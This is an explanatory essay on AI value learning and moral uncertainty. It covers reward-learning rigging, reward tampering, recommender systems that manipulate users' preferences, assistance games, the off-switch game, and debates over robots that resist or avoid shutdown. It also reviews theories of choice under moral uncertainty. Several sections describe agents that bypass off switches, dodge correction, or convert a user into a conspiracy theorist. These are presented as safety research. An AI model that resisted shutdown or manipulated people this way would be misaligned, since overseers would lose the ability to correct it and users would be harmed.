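| | Score on function 1 | Score on function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a, which leads to function 1 | 1 | −1 |
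| Action b, which leads to function 2 | 2 | 0 |

The agent expects 1 from action a and 0 from action b, so it chooses a, although b scores higher on both reward functions. A riggable process may, by luck, do no harm with one set of reward functions.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a grid of four squares by three. The agent starts with its father one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The money is worth 10 on the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 on the doctor function, and each move subtracts 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, the two functions stay at 50% each. The researchers trained the agents with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times.

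They compared a standard agent with a *counterfactual* one, for which the correct function is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The table gives the expected scores for the best policies. The "true" score is judged by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
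| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks its father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent can predict what its mother will say, but her answer counts only once the agent has walked over and heard it. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them, because it would lose its half-share in the banker function by asking. The experiment illustrates the theorems in a world built to fit them, so it doesn't show how often a system trained for a practical purpose would behave like this.

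The same counterfactual trick can make any learning process uninfluenceable. A designer could tell an agent to maximize the reward function that someone *will* put in an envelope in an hour, but the agent could then put in its own. If the instruction refers instead to the function the person *would have* put in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. But the designer has to specify that counterfactual in advance, and according to the paper, a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for designers who aren't sure they specified the process correctly, because they have the greatest need to modify it.

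### Rigging and Lewis's proof

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss Lewis, but we can compare the two kinds of failure. The robot did nothing to bring about the nurse's note, so Desire-as-Belief fails even if the agent has no influence over what it learns.

The child who asks the parent with the convenient answer has the opposite problem. Once her mother has said "banker", she is certain that the banker function is correct, and her desires follow it. If she had remained unsure, she could have averaged over the candidate functions, as in Broome's formula. Her desires fit her beliefs about value at every stage, but she chose those beliefs by choosing whom to ask. So a link between belief and desire can hold throughout learning and still give an agent a reason to interfere with what it learns.

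She isn't irrational by the standards of decision theory either. Like Dewey's agent, she in effect maximizes one fixed function. The paper notes that nobody could tell from that function alone whether the process was riggable. The problem is that before she asks, there is no fact about which career is correct, so her credences aren't about anything. Lewis's Å, by contrast, is a fixed proposition, so a robot can't expect to raise or lower its credence in Å. An uninfluenceable learner that averages over its candidates avoids both failures.

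Both failures also involve remarks that mix facts and values, the nurse's "A or Å" and "The right one is the hard one". In each case, the unconditional credence in a claim about value leaves out how that credence depends on the facts, and this dependence matters. The equation that survived Lewis's proof, V(A) = P(Å | A), instead uses a credence given A, and Armstrong's stronger rule uses probabilities given h.

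### When the owner's preferences can change too

An agent might also tamper with its reward directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, and gives design principles that together remove the incentive for both. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still relies on this analysis, and on a 2016 result that self-modification is harmless if an agent evaluates the future with its *current* utility function.

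That advice suits an agent whose utility function is already right. An agent still learning its values can't simply follow it, because it would then judge future choices by its current mixture of candidate utility functions. That is why the agent in the cake example refused to ask its programmer. To be safe from tampering and still willing to learn, an agent has to keep a fixed standard for what makes a candidate correct and treat the mixture as its current beliefs about which candidate meets that standard.

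Human preferences are an obvious standard, but an AI system can change those too, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system will act more than twice and maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each action, it will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have much the same objective, and that many methods of training language models on human feedback have similar problems.

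The theorems about rigging need care when applied to systems like these, because they describe the best policy for an agent that knows the relevant probabilities, however it was trained. They can therefore show what a training objective rewards, but not whether a particular model has learned to exploit it.

A designer could avoid the incentive to convert Bob by judging the system by the preferences he has when it starts. The system can't affect those, so its learning process would be uninfluenceable. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy is to keep him one by showing him more conspiracy theories. A more realistic case, from Carroll and colleagues, is a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question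 them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

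## A robot that learns what a human wants

Designers can set these problems aside by assuming that a person's preferences stay fixed and that she knows what they are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made both assumptions in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they described value learning as a cooperative game between a human and a robot. Both players are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows it, so the robot has to infer it from her actions. Researchers now call such games *assistance games*.

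### The game and the robot's rule

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or CIRL game, has these parts:

- a set of world states, with a probability for each next state given the current one and what both players do
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- a set of reward parameters θ, each of which stands for something the human might want
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which scores a state and a pair of actions on the assumption that θ is what she wants
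- a starting probability for each combination of state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor from 0 to 1, which can make later rewards count for less

Only the human learns θ at the start. After that, the human and the robot see all of each other's actions. Because θ never changes, the robot can't rig the outcome by choosing whom to ask, as the child did with her parents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players can do as well as possible even if the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its credences over θ. When the robot has no more chances to learn, its rule is simple. It takes the action a for which this sum is highest:

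Σ P(θ | what the robot has seen) · R(s, a; θ)

This is the average in Dewey's value-loading formula, with the human's preferences as the standard of correctness.

In the paper's example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot knows that she makes two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. If she makes two staples, the robot's average estimate of θ falls to 1/6. It then values 90 staples at 75 and 50 of each at 50, so it makes staples.

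Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In this game, she would do worse by acting that way. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 to her and making one of each is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

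The robot can't infer the human's preferences from her actions alone, because it also needs to know how she chooses what to do. How an action changes the robot's credences depends on what the human would have done in every other case, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls a distinctive feature of assistance games.

### The standing aim

A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning may work out that its owner wants coffee in the morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that "we don't want the robot to want coffee". They therefore give the robot one fixed objective, to maximize the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns her reward function.

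This is very close to how a Humean describes anyone's actions. The robot makes coffee because it wants its owner to have what she wants and believes that she wants coffee. If she switches to tea, the robot's belief changes and it makes tea, but its basic desire stays the same.

The robot's beliefs also seem to be the wrong kind to support an anti-Humean view, because they are about the owner's psychology. A con man could know that she wants coffee without being at all inclined to make it. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* describes learning the human's utility function as "merely" knowing more about the world, which even a permanently misaligned agent would try to do for its own purposes.

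An anti-Humean's best reply is probably that the fixed objective is a rule of reasoning, not a desire. The robot also has a fixed rule, conditionalization, for getting from old credences to new ones, and nobody counts that rule among its beliefs. The objective likewise contains nothing about coffee, tea or tablets. It only takes the robot from believing "she would like tea" to wanting to make tea, so everything specific in the robot's desires comes from its beliefs. May's refusal to treat a mere disposition as a desire supports this reply.

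The reply works against anyone who infers a desire just from the fact that the robot moves, but it has two weaknesses. First, as with Dewey's agent, a designer could reverse the sign of the robot's objective without changing its credences. An anti-Humean then has to say that the reversed robot reasons badly, as it would if the designer had broken its updating rule, but nothing in the mathematics supports that. Second, it is hard to see why rationality would require an agent to serve this particular person. An anti-Humean can at least claim that every rational agent should care about what is good, but nobody thinks every rational agent should care whether this woman gets her coffee.

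### The off-switch game

The standing aim can give a robot a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can bypass its off switch and act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the owner has missed her tablets and the robot is considering calling her daughter. On a new scale, the call is worth 10 to the owner if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot's credence that she wants the call is 0.7, calling at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. If the robot waits for her decision, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the call if she wants it and switch the robot off if she doesn't. Waiting therefore has an expected value of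 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot gains an expected 6 by waiting, because the call has a 0.3 chance of harming her by 20, and she would block it in that case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. As in Good's theorem about free information, the robot can't expect to do worse by finding out what she would decide.

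The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At a credence of 0.99, ringing at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. Waiting is only slightly better, so the robot will stop doing it if it thinks the owner makes mistakes too often. The last column of the table gives the error rate at which waiting stops being better, assuming she is equally likely to make the wrong choice in either case.

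| Credence that she wants the call | Ring at once | Wait for a reliable owner | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

This is sometimes what we want. In an example from the paper, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's credences about the value of an action form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

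σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the human's chance of approving the action rises as the action gets better for her. A correction occurs when she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, the slope would be zero and her corrections would only do harm, so the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

Keeping the robot unsure of what the human wants may keep it deferential, but it also makes the robot less useful. In the paper's simulations, robots produce the most value when they are as uncertain as their evidence warrants, and extra uncertainty reduces that value more when more actions are available.

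Even a robot with the right credences may have no reason to wait. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Good's theorem assumes an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid information, because information is sometimes misleading. A robot that understands how it works will not be certain that it will update this way, because exact conditionalization is often too hard to compute and any physical mechanism can fail.

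The robot might also mishear the answer. Neth considers an assistant that thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Asking would become the worse option if the assistant had little more than a 1% chance of confusing "yes" and "no".

### Learning enough to stop deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the owner's preferences only from what she does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as an important limitation. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, spend the evening reading her letters at a loss of 0.1, and find out for certain whether she wants the call. At a credence of 0.7, this plan is worth 7 − 0.1 = 6.9. Waiting for the owner to decide is worth 7 if she is perfectly reliable, but only 5.7 if she makes the wrong choice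 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky develops this point in an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that has three equally likely theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the AI starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, and the AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it guessed between the other two theories, it would expect to achieve half of what is possible by the correct theory. Letting the programmer switch it off is better if humans, pursuing what they want, would achieve more than half. With a million theories instead of three, humans would need to achieve only a tiny fraction for shutting down to be better.

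But the AI could instead resist being switched off, find out which theory is correct, and then act on it. This is better than shutting down, so an AI that foresees this option will have a reason to resist from the beginning. The result is a disaster if humans want none of the three things. Once the AI has learned that their favourite colour is red, it will make red paperclips, and it can't learn from their protests that they want something else, because its designers gave every other possibility a credence of zero.

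*Updated deference*, an article on the problem, argues that it wouldn't help if designers made human preferences impossible to learn completely. The AI would stay unsure only if people's behaviour fit equally well with all the remaining theories of what they want, and it would prefer shutting down only if that behaviour also achieved good results by all those theories. But a capable AI could probably find something that does even better by all of them, and it would rather do that than shut down.

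Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both 2016 papers, replied to Yudkowsky in the 2022 exchange. He said that a sensible prior would never rule out the truth and put all its weight on paperclips. If the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that was 0.1% different, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. He also thought that the AI should ask permission before it continues observing, unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

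Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that under any learning rule we can state today, the AI's average utility function at that point would be far from human values. If someone did find a perfect rule, the AI would do what humans want but still wouldn't let anyone correct it. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the two mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

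Whether Russell is right about the 99.9% depends on what "0.1% different" means. If it means that no outcome's value is off by much, he is right, more or less by definition. If it means a small error in the program that assigns the values, he could be wrong, because a tiny mistake in a program can change those values enormously.

### One wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of this kind of mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it.

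In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game across all games, and the human never gains more than 2 in a game, so the human loses on average. An off switch doesn't help. Under the faulty formula, continuing is better than stopping for every value of θ, so the robot treats an order to stop as a human mistake.

Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey the switch. The human orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. Nine robots in ten then earn 1 and the faulty tenth earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the point at which the human could stop it if it can find a way to do so. A large reward for shutting down would make faulty robots stop, but working robots would shut down too.

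Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that a robot with the correct credences over θ does no harm on average by disobeying. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this behaviour is desirable or a flaw. Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a while, checks whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying if the model fails. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and classifies both as "a". It correctly predicts "a" every time, passes the check, and then performs the bad action for ever.

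Carey thinks an off switch has to work when everything else has gone wrong, so it should depend on a small module that people can verify, not on the whole prior and reward function being right. He isn't arguing that assistance games are useless. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and proves that no agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class, where the agent can shut down or tamper with its reward. It instead proposes a ranked list of rewards, in which the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards above it.

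Carey's faulty robot has the same credences about θ as a working robot but wants something very different. A designer might say that it still has the standing aim of serving the human and has a false belief about how θ affects her, while a Humean might say that it has a different desire. Direction of fit favours the Humean, because beliefs are supposed to change in response to evidence, and no evidence can correct the robot's sign error.

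### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

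| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives them an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant whose only aim is to help a perfectly rational person will sometimes bypass her off switch.

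Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, it can always defer without doing worse. It never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant beyond what it knows itself. They also find surprising cases in which giving the human more information, or giving the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less.

The assistant could try to fix this by telling her what kind of code it has. If either of them can pass on everything they have observed, the other can make all the decisions. But if they can exchange only a little information, communicating can again lead the assistant to defer less.

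On average, the human does better if this assistant sometimes bypasses the switch. But she may not be able to tell it apart from Carey's faulty robot, which would also ignore her and expect good results. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which a CIRL agent is "shutdown aligned", including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Deference may be even harder to secure with several agents. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether corrigibility carries over from single agents to groups.

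### Building an assistant

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human can see the blueprint of the house. Both gain a point for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and lose a point for each wrong one.

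When trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues think it was too hard to learn both what the human wanted and how to help from the same noisy signal. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location and predicts what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses those estimates to compare possible actions. The network also learns to imitate the search's choices.

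The researchers needed a model of human behaviour to train the assistant. Models that chose the best actions built faster than people do and predicted people's actions poorly. The researchers preferred a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded in 18 sessions. They compared AssistanceZero with an assistant they trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as companies fine-tune language models on examples of good answers.

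| Assistant | Building actions the simulated human needed | Share of the house the assistant built | Real people's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the imitator, though, since the expert had helped in only half of the 18 sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full training on human ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because that method doesn't fit a game in which two players act together.

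The experiment shows that a machine can act well on its credences about an enormous number of possible goals. It doesn't test the harder part of value learning, because the blueprint specifies exactly what the human wants.

AssistanceZero also complicates the Humean reading. During search, the system keeps its credences and its objective in separate parts, as a Humean would expect. But when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well. In that version, no separate component applies an aim to the credences. A Humean can still say that training built the aim into the network, but can no longer identify a line of code that contains it.

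Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The model would talk to a simulated user whose task it isn't given, and a second model would judge whether it had completed the task. Training would then encourage the assistant to ask questions and give it less incentive to deceive the user, since the judge would have the real task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language-model assistants that have to decide when to ask a user what she means. It represents her possible intentions as sentences in ordinary language. In its tests, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user, which is more realistic than giving the assistant a perfect model. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks a question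 when it is very uncertain about a person's goal and interrupting her would cause little trouble.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All these designs assume that the human wants something definite. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* doubts that people have utility functions at all. Its author had spent the day frowning while writing and deleting drafts, and wondered whether an AI would infer a preference for doing that. People want different things at different times, and they can want something under one description and reject it under another. A designer has to decide how the robot should interpret all this, and a bad decision could be as harmful as a badly written goal. Russell replied that finding a method is still progress, just as writing down a correct procedure for square roots does more than pass the problem on.

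*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a single utility function can't represent values that people are unable to weigh against each other. It proposes that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on.

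*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) changes the form of the human preferences that the robot aims to satisfy. A person's preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pair of options, they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. Utilities are *non-Archimedean* if no amount of some lesser good can make up for losing a greater one. The ranked rewards in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* are also non-Archimedean. Both changes complicate the robot's standing aim, but that aim is still to give people what they want.

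That limits what the robot can be unsure about. The household robot was 60% sure that its owner's wellbeing matters more than her stated wishes. In an assistance game, this can only mean that she herself probably cares more about her wellbeing. If the robot discovered that she really would rather skip the tablets and accept the consequences, it would have nothing left to be unsure about, even if she was making a terrible mistake.

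## Agents that act on credences in moral theories

A robot could know exactly what its owner wants and still be unsure whether to help her get it, because it is unsure which moral theory is true. For example, it might be 60% confident in a theory on which her wellbeing is what matters and 40% confident in one on which her stated wishes are. People are often in a similar position, and theologians were arguing about it in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists thought you should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and might allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

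### Averaging over moral theories

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that a morally uncertain person should, when possible, maximize *expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an option on a theory T, written c_T(A), is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. The expected choiceworthiness is the average over theories, weighted by the person's credence in each:

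EC(A) = Σ P(T) · c_T(A)

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with her money. She gives some credence to an impartial theory, on which she should fund the most effective charity, and rather more to a theory on which she has special obligations to her family.

| | Impartial theory (credence 0.4) | Family theory (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
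|---|---|---|---|
| Give to a malaria charity | 1000 | 40 | 424 |
| Give to close relatives | 10 | 60 | 40 |

She should therefore give to the charity, even though she thinks the family theory is more likely to be true. But a theory's numbers represent only how it orders the options and how the differences between them compare. If we multiply both numbers in the family column by 100, we have the same theory on a different scale. The charity now scores 2,800 and the relatives 3,604, so she should give to her relatives. Any multiplier above 33 changes the verdict, and neither theory determines which multiplier is right.

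The robot's preference is much easier to reverse. It rated the desirability of a phone call from the daughter at 6.8 and of no call at 6.4, on the assumption that a 10 for wellbeing and a 10 for respected wishes are equally good. Making each point on the wishes scale worth just over a fifth more would reverse the preference.

One way to avoid the problem is to act on whichever theory you find most probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can be reckless. If you are 49% sure that some animals have moral standing, you would ignore that possibility, even if you might hurt them badly for a small human benefit. The rule also depends on how you count theories. If your credence is spread over hundreds of slightly different theories, you might have to follow one that you think is less than 1% likely.

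Philosophers have also tried to put the theories on a common scale. If two theories both count welfare as valuable and differ only on whether beauty is too, we can reasonably let a unit of welfare count the same on both. That doesn't help with theories as different as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. With only two options, though, his rule always picks the one that is better on the more probable theory when the theories disagree, so the lottery winner would give to her relatives however much was at stake for the charity. Because the rule rescales the theories for every new decision, someone who follows it can also make a series of choices that is worse than another series on every theory she takes seriously.

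### How the rule relates to expected goodness

Expected choiceworthiness looks a lot like Broome's thesis that desirability equals expected goodness. To see when they agree, we can sort possible worlds by which theory is correct in them. Jeffrey's formula then gives

V(A) = Σ P(T | A) · V(A ∧ T)

This equals EC(A) if the agent values A, given T, at c_T(A) and A provides no evidence about which theory is correct, so that P(T | A) = P(T). If c_T(A) also measures how good the world would be given A, on a single scale shared by all the theories, then both formulas are Broome's average.

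Broome's formula therefore doesn't avoid the problem of scales. It requires "the world is good to degree 7" to mean the same thing whichever theory is correct, and the lottery winner doesn't know how to ensure that.

MacAskill and Ord's rule still differs from Broome's thesis. A moral theory might give you a strong reason not to lie even if lying would make the world better. We can represent that reason by counting the lie as part of the outcome, but then the numbers no longer measure goodness in the ordinary sense. The rule is also about what people should choose, and someone could follow it reluctantly, whereas Broome's thesis is about what rational people desire.

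### Whether Lewis's proof threatens the rule

Suppose everything is either good, with value 1, or not good, with value 0. The expected value of A then seems to be the credence that A is good, and this is the equation in Lewis's proof that desire cannot equal belief in goodness. In the lecture slides *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, Weatherson (2018) says he was wrong to think the proof showed "moral uncertaintism" to be incoherent. He uses the term for the strong view that we have an overriding duty to maximize what we reasonably believe is good.

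His explanation starts with Hero, who must choose between A and B. We are 50% sure that A would be good and 90% sure that B would be. But Hero has excellent judgement about acts like A and no special judgement about acts like B, so if she does A, we will be certain that it was good. We should presumably hope that she does A. Yet Hero herself would be reasoning strangely if she picked A because her picking it would be a sign of its goodness. If she chose for that reason, she wouldn't be using the judgement that makes her choice good evidence.

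Weatherson compares this to Newcomb's problem, where we might hope that a friend takes one box even though taking both is arguably the better choice. He concludes that there are two kinds of moral uncertaintism. The evidential kind maximizes P(Å | A), the credence that A is good given that Hero does it, and recommends A. The causal kind maximizes P(Å) and recommends B.

Lewis's proof needs both the equation V(A) = P(Å) and Jeffrey's formula for desirability. The evidential uncertaintist rejects the equation because it would favour B, while the causal uncertaintist rejects Jeffrey's formula because it weights worlds by their probability given A. Weatherson concludes that no one accepts the argument.

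His defence of the evidential kind seems right, since Lewis himself did not reject the equation V(A) = P(Å | A). The causal kind is less secure because Weatherson admits that he hasn't found a good way to interpret Å in a causal model, and Williams derived a causal version of the independence claim from the equation between causal value and P(Å). However, someone who averages over moral theories doesn't need either equation.

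The nurse can show this with one more note: "Either her daughter phones tonight, or wellbeing matters more." If the robot thought there was a 50% chance that the daughter would phone, the note raises its credence in the wellbeing theory from 0.6 to 0.75. But its credence in that theory, given that the daughter phones, stays at 0.6.

| | Before the note | After it, with credences given each option | After it, with overall credences |
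|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.25 |
| No call | 6.4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The middle column follows Jeffrey's formula. The right-hand column gives expected choiceworthiness under MacAskill and Ord's formula. A causal theorist would calculate the same values, because a phone call doesn't affect which moral theory is true. The two methods give different numbers, but neither leads to a contradiction.

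Weatherson also raises a puzzle about moral learning. Suppose a possible world specifies only what happens and whether that is good. For a single proposition, there are then four worlds, since the proposition can be true or false and things can be good or not. Hero finds all four equally likely. Then an argument convinces her that it would be good if the proposition were true. That rules out the world where the proposition is true and things aren't good, so if she conditionalizes, her credence in the proposition falls from a half to a third. But learning that something would be good shouldn't make her less confident that it is true.

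The puzzle disappears if each world also specifies how good things would have been if events had gone differently. Hero then starts with eight worlds, the argument rules out four, and the proposition is true in half of those that remain. Weatherson worries that two people could then have different beliefs but the same dispositions to behave, which functionalists like him don't want to allow. Value learners already work this way, because each candidate utility function scores every possible course of events. A designer needn't share Weatherson's worry, since two machines can store different credences even if nothing they do reveals the difference.

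Weatherson shows that, with the simpler worlds, a Humean can redescribe any agent of this kind. Suppose one robot has credence 0.3 that the daughter phones and the call is good, and 0.2 that she phones and the call isn't good. Another has credence 0.5 that she phones, no beliefs about goodness, and a desire of strength 0.6 for a call. As long as they learn only plain facts, the two robots will always have the same credence that she phones and the same strength of desire for a call.

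### Caring about what is right

Weatherson still rejects moral uncertaintism, for a reason unrelated to Lewis. He thinks good people take account of their uncertainty about the physical facts, but respond to what is actually right rather than to their guesses about it, however reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues elsewhere that someone who follows her moral credences must be motivated to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He calls this a fetish, because she cares about rightness itself and not about the things that make acts right. A good father, for example, feeds his daughter because she is hungry, not because he has concluded that feeding her is probably obligatory.

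The usual reply is that we don't know which moral principles are true and have to decide somehow. A person who does what she believes is right also seems to deserve some credit, even if she is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a cleverer reply from Abelard Podgorski. When someone's moral beliefs and factual beliefs depend on each other, a rule that ignores the moral ones will sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be worse than another available act.

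Weatherson's objection applies most directly to a robot with one permanent goal, to do whatever matters most. A designer could avoid the fetish by making the robot care about wellbeing with weight 0.6 and about wishes with weight 0.4, and giving it no goal of doing what is right. But then the robot would have no reason to change the weights when it learned more, because they would no longer be guesses about anything. A robot that revises its values for a reason needs some concern for getting them right. A designer also can't carry out the instruction "respond to what is in fact right" without knowing what is right.

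### Asking how much the agent would care

Makins thinks the problem of scales comes from asking the wrong question. Decision theory is usually a theory of how to pursue your own ends, but expected choiceworthiness doesn't mention the agent's ends at all. It asks how much value a theory assigns to an option. Makins would ask how much the agent desires the option *on the supposition that the theory is true*:

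ED(A) = Σ d(A | T) · P(T)

Here d(A | T) reflects the compromise the agent would make between what the theory requires and everything else she cares about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the lottery winner imagines the impartial theory is true, she desires giving to the charity at 60 and giving to her relatives at 30. If she imagines the family theory is true, she desires them at 10 and 70. Giving to the charity then scores 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30, and giving to her relatives scores 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 54.

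This deals with the problem of scales, because all the numbers measure the strength of her desires. It also lets her include theories that have no numbers. The Ten Commandments forbid lying but give no measure of how bad a lie is, yet she can still imagine that they are binding and ask how much she would then want to tell a friend the truth about his bad singing. A third problem is "swamping", in which a theory she thinks is almost certainly false determines her choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. On Makins's proposal, this can happen only if she would care enormously if the theory were true.

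Richard Bradley objects to comparisons of this kind. He regards a supposition as a standpoint from which we evaluate things, so a desire under one supposition can't be stronger or weaker than a desire under another. Makins replies that Bradley's own example, of wanting to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains, makes such a comparison. The formula only requires the agent to compare differences between desires under one supposition with differences under another, because adding the same number to all the desires under one supposition would change every option's total equally.

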